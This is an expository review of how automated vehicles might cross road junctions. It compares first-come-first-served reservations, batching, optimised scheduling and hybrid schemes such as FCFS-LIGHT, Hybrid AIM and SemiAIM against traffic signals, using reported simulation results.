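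Yang and colleagues also applied automation to signal control. They simulated a twelve-lane junction, where a third of the vehicles turned left, under first come, first served control, the collision-point optimisation described earlier, and four fixed signal phases. The phases needed no physical lights because each automated vehicle learned the green times in advance and adjusted its speed over the last 600 metres to arrive at the right moment, without stopping if possible. For each traffic pattern, they used the cycle length that gave the lowest average delay.

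In light traffic, vehicles lost almost no time under either form of reservation and up to 8 seconds under the fixed phases. As traffic grew, delay under the reservations rose abruptly. Under first come, first served, average delay was 8.2 seconds at 2.0 arriving vehicles per second and 118.9 seconds at 2.1. Under the fixed phases, it was 14.1 seconds even at 4.0 vehicles per second, the highest level tested. The next table gives the traffic level, in arriving vehicles per second, at which delay began to climb steeply. The first column gives the minimum distance required between vehicles.

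| Minimum distance | First come, first served | Collision-point optimisation | Fixed phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.1 | 3.4 | above 4.0 |
| 4 m | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With a distance of 8 metres, the phases gave the lowest delay at arrival rates of about 1 vehicle per second and above. Larger distances increased delay least for the phases, because most vehicles in a phase follow one another. Changing the arrival rate every two minutes, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, made little difference to any of the three.

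These failures seem to contradict the 2008 experiments, in which first come, first served handled 2.5 vehicles per second on the same number of lanes. Left turns probably explain much of the difference, because they cross the most paths and made up a third of the traffic here, compared with a twentieth in the 2008 experiments. Speeds were also lower here, at most 15 metres per second compared with 25.

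To carry four vehicles per second over twelve lanes, the signal in this comparison must let ten cars per lane cross in every 30-second cycle. The four changeovers take 3 seconds each, which leaves an average of 4.5 seconds of green per phase, so cars must pass about 0.45 seconds apart, compared with 1.9 seconds for human drivers. With the ordinary signal in the earlier example, which had separate left-turn phases, a lane could carry about 370 vehicles per hour on average. First come, first served carried about 600 per lane with a distance of 1 metre and just over 400 with 4 metres. By this rough measure, it carries more vehicles than a signal for human drivers, though only slightly more at 4 metres, and fewer than a signal for automated platoons.

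The intersection's layout also matters. At a T-junction, where the side road ends at the main road, the collision-point optimisation gave the lowest delay at every traffic level. Two of the three signal phases there served only a left turn from one direction, so a signal wasted much of its cycle. The T-junction also had fewer collision points, which let the solver plan for more vehicles at once.

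### Side roads, platoons and route choice

Some disadvantages of the first-come, first-served rule do not show up at a single junction. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016), in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, constructed three cases in which signals outperform the rule.

In the simplest example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. Every 6 seconds, the junction can serve six main-road cars, two side-road cars, or a mixture such as three and one. Six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road in each of the first two intervals, and none arrive after that. A signal can let all twelve main-road cars through first, so that only the four side-road cars wait, for 12 seconds each, giving a total delay of 48 seconds. First come, first served alternates between the roads and sends three main-road cars and one side-road car in each interval,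 giving a total delay of 96 seconds. The delay is longer because the rule does not account for each side-road car using as much capacity as three main-road cars.

First come, first served can also delay platoons. Engineers often time the signals along a main road so that a group of cars meets one green after another. Suppose six cars are travelling in such a group while two cars approach the next junction on a side road. The side-road cars are on a longer link, so they enter it earlier and request their reservations 6 seconds before the group does. Under first come, first served they go first, and the six cars lose 6 seconds each, 36 in total. Coordinated signals would have delayed the two side-road cars instead, for a total of 12 seconds. A manager that waited for more requests before deciding could avoid some of these cases, but a longer side road would give its cars a longer head start.

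The worst case for reservations arises when drivers choose their own routes. In one example, two roads connect the same places. One takes 80 seconds and can carry 2,400 vehicles per hour, while the other takes 60 seconds and can carry only 1,200. With a signal where they rejoin, cars on the short road wait nearly 30 seconds on average, so all 1,800 vehicles per hour take the longer road and traffic flows freely. Reservations remove most of that wait. The short road is then quicker for each driver, so everyone takes it, and its queue grows by 600 vehicles per hour while the demand lasts. Preventing this would require an artificial delay or a toll on the short road, even when no other vehicle needs the junction.

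Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of Austin, Texas, with demand data from the regional planning organisation. On a stretch of two main roads with five signalised junctions, the average trip took 26.4 minutes with signals and 32.5 with first come, first served. They attributed much of the added time to cars from side roads holding up the main road. On the I-35 motorway, replacing ordinary merging with reservations lengthened trips from 5.4 to 15.6 minutes at 70% of full demand. There the vehicles on the ramps waited, perhaps because only the front vehicle in each lane can make a request, so three vehicles can do so on a three-lane motorway but only one on a ramp.

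However, first-come, first-served reservations cut the average trip from 15.5 to 7.5 minutes at full demand in a simulation of downtown Austin, a network with 546 intersections. Most streets there are similar in size, and drivers can avoid a congested junction by taking a parallel street. The simulation represented each junction by the capacity of a few zones and did not track individual paths, so it supports the general pattern better than the exact size of the gain. Together with the small examples, this result suggests that first come, first served works well on a grid of similar streets and badly where a busy road meets a minor one.

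One way to correct the imbalance is to give longer queues a larger share of the junction. Some researchers have proposed auctions, in which vehicles bid for reservations. In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that much of the gain over first come, first served came from the randomness of auctions, which lets longer queues through more often.

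### Batches

The most direct remedy for heavy traffic is to let several cars from the same road go one after another. Let T₁ be the time a car needs when the next one comes from the same road, and T₂ the longer time it needs when the next one comes from the crossing road. If two equally busy roads send cars at random and the manager serves them in order of arrival, the road changes after every second car on average, and the mean time per car is

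(T₁ + T₂) / 2

If the manager sends batches of n cars from each road in turn, only one car in n is followed by a change of road, and the mean time per car falls to

T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) / n

Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, put the difference between T₂, the minimum time between cars from different roads, and T₁, the minimum time between cars from the same road, at about 1.47 seconds. If T₁ is 1 second, serving cars in order of arrival allows about 2,070 cars per hour through the crossing. Batches of five allow about 2,780, and batches of ten about 3,140. As batches get longer, the flow approaches 3,600 cars per hour, the same as for one road with no cross traffic.

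Long batches are unfair to cars waiting on the other road, and they bring no benefit when traffic is light. Tachet and colleagues therefore vary the batch size with traffic. When a car has to wait, the manager collects the requests that arrive during a period as long as that car's delay. It then sends the waiting car and the others from its road, followed by the cars from the crossing road. If no car has to wait, no batch forms and cars cross first come, first served. A cap on batch size prevents a busy road from shutting out a quiet one.

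They derived capacity and delay mathematically for two one-lane roads that cross. As the cap on the batch size rises, capacity approaches twice that of a fixed-time signal, whereas first come, first served has only slightly more capacity than the signal. Delay falls even when capacity does not rise much, as Tachet and colleagues show for three traffic levels:

| Vehicles per second | Fixed-time signal | First come, first served | Batches |
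|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.49 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

The signal is close to capacity in the last row, so the gap of almost 100 seconds is a poor guide to ordinary conditions. The other two columns give a more useful comparison, in which batches barely reduce delay in light traffic but halve it at the highest traffic level. *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* reports that, in a separate simulation, the same kind of control saturates between 650 and 750 vehicles per hour per lane.

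The doubled capacity depends on how much time the signal loses when it changes. Tachet and colleagues assume 5 to 8 seconds per changeover, about five times the 1.47 seconds lost in a switch between batches. Yang and colleagues' phases for automated vehicles lose 3 seconds, and these phases outperformed both kinds of reservation in heavy traffic. Alternating batches from the two roads are in effect very short phases whose length adapts to the queue, and a good reservation system becomes more like a good signal as traffic increases.

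Yu and colleagues also group vehicles into batches, but they use an optimisation model that chooses the size of each batch and the order of service together. The model gave lower delay than both first come, first served and the actuated signal. Like the collision-point timetable, it is solved as a mixed-integer linear program.

### Searching for a better order

Batching only groups cars by road, whereas the collision-point optimisation searches for the best order of all the vehicles it has data on. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the optimisation handled about 60% more traffic than first come, first served before breaking down. It was slightly slower in extremely light traffic, because a simplification in the model makes vehicles brake a little as they approach.

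Li and colleagues propose a faster search that assigns priorities. Their program starts with every vehicle at its earliest time and highest speed, ignoring collisions. It then picks a pair of vehicles that would collide and computes two solutions, one with each vehicle giving way. It continues from the solution with the smaller sum of exit times and moves on to the next collision. A pair cannot collide again once the program has decided which vehicle gives way, so n vehicles need at most n(n − 1)/2 decisions.

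To replan the vehicle that gives way, the program lists the periods when each collision point on its path is still free. It then looks for an entry time and a constant speed that take the vehicle through all the points within those periods. This leaves a linear program with only two variables, the entry time and the inverse of the speed.

The four cars from the earlier example show how the search works and where it can go wrong. If it begins with the northern and eastern cars, it makes the eastern car wait, because this adds 0.97 seconds of delay and making the northern car wait would add 1.17. The western car gives way to the northern one for the same reason. The eastern car, now due at 1.07 seconds, conflicts with the southern car. Holding the eastern car until 1.37 adds another 0.3 seconds, while holding the southern car until 2.13 would add 1.83, so the eastern car waits. The western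 car also gives way to the southern one, and the search ends at the best timetable, with a total delay of 2.13 seconds.

But if the search begins with the eastern and southern cars, making the southern car wait seems better, because it causes a delay of 0.87 seconds, against 1.27 if the eastern car waits. The search never revisits this decision and ends up sending the eastern and western cars first, for a total delay of 2.83 seconds, which is still less than the 3.37 seconds under first come, first served. Li and colleagues tested a more thorough version of the search and found that it ran much more slowly and hardly improved the timetables.

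They compared the search with the exact optimisation and with first come, first served at a simulated junction with eight entry lanes, running 100 simulations for each setting. Total travel time with the search was never more than 10% above the optimum, while first come, first served was more than 100% above it in the worst case. With 500 vehicles per hour per lane and 40 vehicles to schedule, the search gave an average delay of 0.9 seconds, compared with an optimum of 0.7. With 800 vehicles per hour per lane and 30 to schedule, the average delay was 2.0 seconds, compared with an optimum of 1.6.

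The exact method often took more than ten times as long to compute. Within one second, the priority search could schedule 62 vehicles at the lower traffic level and 40 at the higher one, enough for a manager that replans every few seconds. But each simulation scheduled only one group of vehicles, all given to the program at the start. The study did not include a signal. It also does not show how the search would perform in the heaviest traffic, because 800 vehicles per lane is well below the level at which Yang and colleagues' optimisation broke down.

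Both the exact optimisation and the search minimise the total for all vehicles, so a lone car on a side road may have to wait while a long stream goes by, because each car in the stream would lose time if it stopped. First come, first served avoids this, and Levin and colleagues consider its fairness a reason the public might accept it. An optimising manager would need an extra rule to prevent such long waits, such as a maximum wait or a cap like the one on batches.

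### Fixed rhythms and vehicles that decide for themselves

Another way to save computation is to fix the timetable in advance and have vehicles fit into it. *Rhythmic Control of Automated Traffic* (2020) proposes a preset rhythm in which conflicting movements use the junction during the same period, each passing through gaps in the other. In a simple case, two one-lane roads cross and a slot comes every 1.07 seconds, alternating between the roads. Each road gets a slot every 2.13 seconds, enough for almost 1,700 cars per hour on each road. The ordinary signal in the first example allowed 1,056 on the main road and 633 on the side road. Each arriving car only needs to adjust its speed to meet a free slot, so the manager does not have to solve a new problem for it.

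Any fixed rhythm wastes slots when traffic is uneven. In the theoretical analysis in *Rhythmic Control of Automated Traffic*, which assumes steady arrivals, capacity rises considerably and delay falls. The paper also simulates changing arrivals and asymmetric junctions. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) combines a rhythm with batches to make it more flexible. Each collision point has its own repeating sequence of very short phases, and vehicles form platoons, sized according to demand, before they negotiate a slot. Because the cycle belongs to the collision point rather than the whole junction, the method can also be used for merges and other layouts.

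*Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) describes a method that uses no intersection manager or radio link. Each vehicle uses its own sensors to measure the positions and speeds of the others, and works out which collision areas it needs and which other vehicles need them. The vehicle that would reach the junction soonest has the highest priority. The ranking is strict, with rare ties settled by a random draw, so vehicles cannot end up waiting for one another in a circle. The limit on how much delay a vehicle tolerates changes with traffic. This is meant to keep delay low when the junction is quiet, and to give high throughput and a balance between movements when it is busy.

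In simulation, this method served more vehicles than an actuated signal and caused less delay than first come, first served. In principle, it would suit the unconnected automated vehicles already on the road. To allow for measurement errors, Soltani and colleagues required each collision area to stay empty for a minimum time between vehicles from different movements. However, the method requires every vehicle to stay in its lane and apply the same priority rule, because a vehicle has no other way to predict what the others will do.

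## Traffic lights for human drivers, reservations for automated vehicles

A human driver cannot request a reservation and would wait forever at a junction that runs only on reservations. Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Human-Usable and Emergency Vehicle–Aware Control Policies for Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed keeping traffic lights for human drivers. Human drivers go on green and stop on red, while an automated vehicle may also cross on red if it has a reservation. Dresner and Stone called the policy FCFS-LIGHT, after first come, first served, and some later papers call it FCFS+Signals.

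### How FCFS-LIGHT decides

The intersection manager controls the lights, so it can determine each lane's colour in advance. Its answer to an automated vehicle's request depends on the colour when the vehicle would arrive.

- **Green:** the manager confirms the request at once.
- **Yellow:** the manager refuses.
- **Red:** the manager simulates the crossing tile by tile, as it does when all traffic is automated, and confirms the request only if every tile is free.

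An automated vehicle facing a red light cannot reserve a tile that another vehicle has already reserved or that is *off limits*, meaning that a car from a lane with a green or yellow light could drive over it. A *green trajectory* is a path that a human driver may lawfully take on the current green light, and FCFS-LIGHT keeps every tile on every green trajectory free while the light lasts. The yellow is long enough for the last car to leave before the manager releases the tiles.

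The manager has no information about where human drivers are, so it treats every place they could be as occupied. If the northbound road has a green light from second 10 to second 40, the manager refuses an eastbound automated car that would arrive at second 25, even if the northbound road is empty.

FCFS-LIGHT acts as an ordinary traffic light when every driver is human. If the lights stay red all the time, it becomes the pure reservation system, which works very well when every vehicle is automated but leaves human drivers stuck at the intersection.

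### Two light patterns

The more lanes have green at once, the less room automated vehicles have to cross on red. Dresner and Stone tried two patterns. In the *all-lanes* pattern, each of the four roads in turn gets a green light in all its lanes, much like some existing signals. The paths of vehicles with a green light then cover so much of the junction that automated vehicles on the other three roads can only turn right. In the *single-lane* pattern, one lane at a time gets green: first the left-turn lane of one road, then its straight-ahead lane, then its right-turn lane, and so on around the junction. Far fewer tiles are off limits at any moment, so automated vehicles can cross on red much more often.

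The second pattern makes human drivers wait a long time. With three lanes on each road, twelve lanes share the cycle. If each gets 5 seconds of green and a 5-second changeover, the cycle lasts two minutes, and a driver who just misses the green waits nearly that long. The capacity formula from earlier gives each lane 1,900 × 5 / 120, or about 79 vehicles per hour. If 360 vehicles arrive per hour in each lane, that is enough when 5% of them (18) have human drivers, but not when half of them (180) do.

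Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, tested both patterns at the simulated three-lane junction described earlier. The simulated human drivers kept two seconds behind the car in front and stopped at a yellow or red light whenever they could. With the all-lanes pattern, average delay fell a little as the automated share rose from zero to 50% and then 90%. At 50%, human drivers waited slightly longer than automated vehicles and no longer than at an ordinary signal. With the single-lane pattern and an automated share above 90%, average delay dropped sharply, and the junction could handle traffic that an ordinary signal could not.

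Part of that improvement came from making human drivers wait. When they made up 5% of the traffic, they waited much longer than the average vehicle, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have at an ordinary signal. Their delay stayed roughly constant as traffic grew, so they waited less than at an ordinary signal only once that signal was overloaded. Dresner and Stone considered this acceptable because the other 95% benefited so much.

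A city using both patterns would have to switch between them while cars are crossing. The 2007 paper describes how to do this without emptying the intersection. The manager notes the latest time at which any car has permission to be in the intersection, say 6 seconds from now. It applies the old pattern to requests for crossings that start before then, and refuses any that would end later. It applies the new pattern to requests for crossings that start after that time. Each request is subject to only one pattern, so the switch is safe if each pattern is safe by itself.

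### Why the gain came so late

Dresner and Stone presented these results as a smooth transition, with lower delay at every stage. Later work by Stone and others was less optimistic about the early stages. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, say that the mild improvement at automated shares of up to 90% comes from automated vehicles turning right on red, which human drivers are also allowed to do in most of the United States. Where the law allows this, or where right-turning traffic has its own lane around the junction, the all-lanes pattern may bring no improvement.

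The queue is another obstacle. Au, Zhang and Stone, in *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a human-driven car waiting at a red light also holds up the automated cars behind it, which then can't use a reservation even if the junction is empty. If the two kinds of car arrive in random order and p is the automated share, the average number of automated cars in front of the first human-driven one is

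p / (1 − p)

The number of cars that can leave on red is one when automated vehicles make up 50% of traffic, four at 80%, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%, so it grows slowly for most of the transition and then very fast at the end. A better light pattern would not change this, but separate lanes for automated vehicles would.

Researchers also disagree about whether automated vehicles should gain more than other traffic. Sharon and Stone list a relative advantage for them among the aims of a good design, because it gives people a reason to switch to cars that they expect to be safer and more efficient. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that such an advantage could turn the public against automated vehicles. This objection applies most clearly to the single-lane pattern, in which people without the equipment wait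 longer in light traffic so that others can wait less.

### Hybrid AIM

Sharon and Stone designed Hybrid AIM for the period before automated vehicles reach 90% of traffic, which they did not expect before 2045. It adds detectors, such as pavement loops, cameras or radar, that register vehicles approaching in each lane. The detectors need not measure speed or direction.

The detectors let the manager ignore green trajectories that no human driver can be using. An *active green trajectory* is one with a human-driven vehicle on it or on the lane that leads to it. Hybrid AIM refuses a request only if it conflicts with an active green trajectory or an existing reservation. In the earlier example, the eastbound car can cross the empty northbound road. Hybrid AIM can still grant every request that FCFS-LIGHT would grant, because the active green trajectories are a subset of all green trajectories.

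One human driver can still block several paths. Suppose the only human-driven car on the northbound road is in a lane from which drivers may go straight on or turn right. Because the driver could do either, both paths are active, and the manager has to refuse a westbound automated car whose path crosses the straight one. If the lane were for right turns only, the westbound car could go.

The detectors register vehicles but don't show whether a human is driving. For each lane, the manager therefore compares v, the number of vehicles detected, with r, the number of different vehicles that have requested entry from that lane and have not yet passed their exit time. If v is greater than r, at least one detected vehicle has not requested entry, and the manager assumes that there is a human driver in the lane.

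The manager also needs time to detect every vehicle that might arrive, so Hybrid AIM refuses any request to enter more than 3.5 seconds ahead. At the simulated speed limit of 25 metres per second, a car 3.5 seconds from the junction is 87.5 metres away, but it needs about 102 metres to stop at the customary braking rate of 10 feet per second squared. To be able to stop before the junction at that rate, an automated car has to start slowing down before it can get a reservation. The problem disappears below about 77 kilometres per hour, so it matters less on most city streets.

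### When the count misses a driver

Sharon and Stone write that this test "will never misidentify" a human-driven vehicle as an automated one, which holds for the errors they discuss. If a radio message is lost, r is too low, and the manager classifies an automated car as human-driven. This wastes some capacity but causes no danger. Unconnected automated vehicles, such as Waymo's, are also classified as human-driven.

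By contrast, an undercount in v can leave a human driver undetected. Suppose a lane holds a motorcycle and an automated car that has sent a request, and the detector overlooks the motorcycle. Both counts are 1, so the manager treats the lane as having no human driver and may send a crossing vehicle through while the motorcyclist has a green light. The same can happen if a camera registers two cars close together as one. The claim is therefore true only if the detectors never overlook a vehicle.

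Even with perfect detectors, the system can miss a human-driven car if the two counts cover different vehicles. Suppose the detectors reach 100 metres up the road and automated cars send requests from 200 metres, the distance in Sharon and Stone's simulation. An automated car at 150 metres adds one to r but nothing to v, so the counts can match even when there is a human-driven car at 50 metres. An automated car that has just entered the junction can cause the same error until its exit time, and so can one that reports the wrong lane. A real system would have to match each request to a detected vehicle, or at least count both over the same stretch of road.

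Lane changes cause a similar problem, because a driver who moves into a lane after the manager has checked it can activate a path whose space is already reserved for another vehicle. Sharon and Stone therefore forbid human drivers to change lanes within range of the detectors. The scheme also depends on human drivers obeying the lights.

### Turning rules and throughput

Sharon and Stone simulated a junction with three entry lanes on each of four roads. Sixty percent of the vehicles went straight, 20% turned left and 20% turned right. They compared Hybrid AIM with a six-phase fixed-time signal, under different rules about which turns each lane allows.

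A rule's degrees of freedom are the number of directions permitted for each lane, minus one, added up over the lanes of a road. The *strict* rule permits one direction per lane, so it has zero degrees of freedom. The *flexible* rule has two, and no two paths from the same road cross. The *loose* rule has four, and some paths from the same road cross. This would be dangerous for human drivers, but automated vehicles can use the loose rule because the manager checks each crossing.

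The next table gives the number of vehicles served per hour when 600 arrive per hour in each lane, or 7,200 in total.

| Automated share | Strict rule for all | Flexible rule for all | Strict for human drivers, loose for automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,989 | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 | 5,804 |

When half the vehicles were automated, reservations raised throughput by 7.6% under the strict turning rule and by 4.4% under the flexible one. With no automated vehicles, switching from the strict to the flexible rule raised throughput by 25%. The turning rules had a much larger effect than the reservations, and a city could change them with new road markings and signs.

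The strict rule performs badly because it confines all straight-ahead traffic to one lane. Each road receives 1,800 vehicles per hour, of which 1,080 go straight. The straight-ahead lane has a green light for 45 seconds of the signal's 126-second cycle, so it can carry roughly 680 vehicles per hour. Most of the apparent gain from reservations in the first column comes from relieving this already overloaded lane.

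The gains were also small when few vehicles were automated. With 1% of vehicles automated, throughput under the flexible rule was 6,239 vehicles, three fewer than with none. Sharon and Stone conclude that Hybrid AIM does not reduce congestion until more than 10% of vehicles are automated. The benefit they claim at 1% is a shorter delay for the automated vehicles themselves. Automated vehicles did best when they had the loose rule and human drivers had the strict one, except in heavy traffic with 50% of vehicles automated. Sharon and Stone recommend this combination during early adoption as an incentive to buy an automated car, although the flexible rule serves more vehicles overall.

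At a T-junction with two lanes on each road, the share of automated vehicles and the choice of rule both mattered less. With 600 vehicles per hour per lane, a 50% share of automated vehicles raised throughput from 3,239 to 3,355 vehicles per hour under the strict rule and from 3,377 to 3,407 under the flexible one. The signal was already close to serving the full demand of 3,600 vehicles per hour.

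### Signals with changing green times

Hybrid AIM requires the manager to know when each light will change. A fixed-time signal follows a set schedule, but the manager can't know exactly when an actuated signal's phase will end, and an adaptive signal also changes the limits on its green times. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) extends Hybrid AIM to actuated and adaptive signals.

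Their manager calculates the earliest and latest times each phase could end. For the phase that is running, it adds the minimum or maximum green time and the clearance time to the phase's start time. For each later phase, it adds that phase's minimum or maximum green time and clearance time to the end time calculated for the phase before it.

For example, suppose every phase has a green of 5 to 12 seconds followed by 7 seconds of yellow and red clearance. If phase A has just turned green, it will end, clearance included, between seconds 12 and 19. Phase B comes next and will end between second 24 (12 + 5 + 7) and second 38 (19 + 12 + 7). Since phase B could begin as early as second 12, the manager has to treat its paths as possibly in use from second 12 to second 38, which is 26 seconds for a phase that lasts at most 19. The uncertainty grows with each later phase.

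Many signals run two sequences of phases, called rings, at the same time. At certain points, called barriers, the ring that arrives first has to wait for the other. If one ring could reach a barrier between seconds 12 and 19 and the other between seconds 15 and 30, both will pass it between seconds 15 and 30.

The manager stores an early and a late bound for each phase. A path counts as green i seconds from now if one of the phases that permit it satisfies

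early ≤ i ≤ late

The paper prints both signs the wrong way round, so the condition would almost never hold, and anyone who programs the method from the text needs to correct them. Its formula for the early bound also subtracts the longest green, rather than the shortest, from the earliest end. In the example this gives second 5 instead of second 12, which is safe but blocks the paths for 7 seconds longer than necessary. As in the original Hybrid AIM, a green path leads to a refusal only if a human driver may be on it.

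Adaptive signals can change their timing after a reservation has been granted. Suppose the manager grants a reservation because phase B cannot start for another 12 seconds. If the adaptive program then shortens phase A, the reservation may no longer be safe. Parks-Young and Sharon therefore let the manager lock the timing parameters a reservation depends on until that reservation expires. A steady stream of reservations could keep the parameters locked permanently, so no reservation may extend further into the future than the shortest possible cycle minus the longest phase. Each phase's parameters are then unlocked at least once per cycle. With four phases like those in the example, the limit is about half a minute.

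### How far ahead a reservation can reach

The range of the detectors usually sets a tighter limit. A human driver who is still out of range when the manager grants a reservation must not be able to reach the junction before the reservation ends. In Parks-Young and Sharon's example, the detectors are 250 metres up the road and no human driver exceeds 90 kilometres per hour, or 25 metres per second. A car just beyond the detectors then needs at least 10 seconds to arrive, so the manager refuses any reservation that would end 10 seconds or more from now. In general,

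longest reservation = detector range / highest speed of a human driver

The result holds only if drivers don't exceed the assumed speed. A driver who approaches at 108 kilometres per hour covers the 250 metres in 8.3 seconds and could enter the junction more than 1.5 seconds before a reservation ends. A cautious engineer would assume a speed well above the limit, which would shorten the reservations, or move the detectors further out.

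The limit on how far ahead cars can reserve must also account for the fastest road at the junction. The simulator's example settings (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022, *Technical Report*) allow reservations up to 14.9 seconds ahead on a road with a speed limit of 13.4 metres per second, and up to 9.95 seconds ahead on a crossing road with a limit of 20.1 metres per second. Both figures equal 200 metres divided by the road's speed limit. If the detectors reach 200 metres on every road, an automated car on the slower road could reserve a crossing 14 seconds ahead, but a driver still undetected on the faster road could arrive in 10. It would be safer to use the lower figure for both roads.

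### Three junctions in Utah

Parks-Young and Sharon tested the extended system on computer models of three junctions in Utah. They used the junctions' actual speed limits and lane layouts, and traffic recorded there from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. on Friday, 8 March 2019. Traffic averaged just under 180 vehicles per hour per lane and peaked at 234 to 273, much lighter than the 600 in the example from the 2017 study.

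Their baseline was also harder to beat. It was the kind of signal such junctions have now, with detectors and timings that follow recent traffic, and it served only human drivers. The next table gives average delay in seconds under each lane's real turning rules. The symbol ≥ marks a lower bound, given where queues grew so long that the simulator could not add vehicles on schedule.

| Junction | Modern signal, 0% automated | Fixed timing, 10% | Fixed timing, 50% | Modern signal with reservations, 10% | Same, 50% | Same, 90% |
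|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Street at 800 North | 30.0 | 41.0 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 9.2 |
| 900 East at 5600 South | ≥ 32.5 | ≥ 68.2 | 32.4 | 29.5 | 20.5 | 6.9 |
| 5600 West at 3500 South | ≥ 33.5 | ≥ 84.9 | ≥ 42.4 | 30.9 | 21.0 | 6.6 |

The original Hybrid AIM needs fixed signal timing, and the loss from this outweighed the gain from reservations, so it did not match the modern actuated signal until about 50% of vehicles were automated at one junction and 60 to 70% at the other two. A city that replaced a good actuated signal with Hybrid AIM would make traffic worse for most of the transition. The 2017 study could not show this because it compared Hybrid AIM only with fixed-time signals.

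The extended version never did worse than the modern signal, and its reductions in delay were statistically significant once more than 15% of vehicles were automated. At a share of 20%, it reduced delay by 11 to 16%. At 50%, it reduced delay by 27% at State Street and by 37% at the other two junctions. Average delay was still between 6.6 and 9.2 seconds when 90% of vehicles were automated, but it was below one second at all three junctions when all of them were.

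These gains come only from automated vehicles crossing on red or through gaps in the green, because the simulated automated cars approached the junction the same way as human-driven ones. Shorter headways would increase the gains. The study left out pedestrians, whose crossing times would remove some of the gaps.

### Blocked lanes and deadlock

The Utah results contradict Sharon and Stone's advice to give automated vehicles more freedom to turn than human drivers. At 900 East, with fixed timing and an automated share of 20%, average delay was at least 56 seconds when all vehicles followed the same turning rules. It was at least 109 seconds when automated vehicles could also turn from lanes where human drivers could not.

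An automated car can request a turn that its green light does not cover. Suppose it requests a left turn from a lane where human drivers may only go straight, while human drivers are coming from the opposite direction. Their paths stay active, so the manager keeps rejecting the request, and the car waits at the stop line on a green light with everybody behind it. At 900 East, the eastbound and westbound roads each have only one lane for straight-ahead traffic, so a single such car can block the road.

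Two such cars can block each other. Suppose two automated cars face each other, both waiting to turn left from such a lane, with a human-driven car behind each. The manager can detect that each lane has a human driver but not which car it is, so it treats both straight-ahead paths as active, although neither human driver can move. Each path crosses the left turn of the automated car opposite, so the manager refuses both cars. Nothing moves in either lane until the lights change, a situation Parks-Young and Sharon call a deadlock.

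The simplest remedy is to give both kinds of vehicle the same turning rules and to allow left turns only when oncoming traffic has a red light. Paths that are green at the same time then never conflict, and an automated car at the front of a queue can always leave on green. However, automated vehicles lose some of their advantage. In the simulations with common rules and fixed timing, their delay closely followed that of human drivers because they were so often stuck behind human-driven vehicles. The 2021 objection about favouritism therefore matters less for these designs than for the single-lane pattern.

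### Human drivers with cruise control and a radio

Human drivers reduce throughput partly because they can't request reservations. Au, Zhang and Stone's design, SemiAIM, lets a driver press a button to have the car request one from the intersection manager. If the manager grants the request, an indicator lights up, and the driver presses a button again to hand over speed control while continuing to steer. If the request fails, the car slows down and the driver follows the traffic lights.

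Such a car can't guarantee an exact path, so its request gives ranges, such as its earliest and latest arrival times and its lowest and highest speeds. The manager reserves every tile the car might touch within those ranges. The more precisely a car can control its speed, the fewer tiles it needs. Au and colleagues tested three levels of equipment.

| Equipment | What the car asks for |
|---|---|
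| Radio only | A whole row of tiles across the junction, for long enough to cover any speed the driver may choose |
| Radio and cruise control | A crossing at constant speed |
| Radio and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead | Permission to follow the car ahead through the junction at a fixed distance |

Drivers cannot turn sharply with cruise control on, so the last two kinds of request are mainly useful for going straight on.

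In simulations with 360 vehicles per hour in each of twelve lanes, average delay was 39.9 seconds when all cars were ordinary human-driven cars and 22.4 seconds when all had SemiAIM equipment, a cut of 44% (the paper prints 46%). When they made up no more than about 40% of traffic, cars with this equipment reduced delay almost as much as fully automated cars did. Above that share, fully automated cars reduced it more, and delay approached zero only when every vehicle was fully automated.

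Cruise control gave significantly lower delay than a radio alone, but the difference was small. Au and colleagues attribute this to their simulated drivers, who controlled their speed very well. Real drivers are less steady, so in practice a car with only a radio would probably need larger reservations and gain less. In a further experiment, Au and colleagues gradually replaced ordinary cars with a mixture of SemiAIM and fully automated ones. The type of cruise control made little difference, and average delay depended mainly on how many drivers had no equipment.

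This makes SemiAIM relevant to the early transition, because adaptive cruise control has been on sale since the late 1990s. However, most cars lack a radio link to an intersection manager, and few junctions have such a manager.

### Later designs

Later researchers kept traffic lights for people and timed crossings for automated vehicles, but replaced the first-come, first-served rule. In *Traffic Control in a Mixed Autonomy Scenario at Urban Intersections* (Ghosh and Parisini, 2022), the controller chooses the best order for all vehicles, then tells each automated vehicle when to cross and directs human drivers with the lights.

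Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Signalized Intersection Control in Mixed Traffic Environment of Connected Vehicles*, studied one automated and one human-driven car on crossing roads, both with a radio link. Hybrid AIM would keep the human driver's green path clear, but their controller can send the automated car across first during the human driver's green light if that driver could not reach the crossing in time even by accelerating as hard as the model allows. In the cases they simulated, the longer of the two cars' delays was much shorter than under Hybrid AIM's first-come rule. They simulated only two cars, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold in a full queue.

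*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) notes that physical tests remain limited, even without human drivers. It presents one in which one-tenth-scale automated cars cross a junction without stopping, guided by a central controller.

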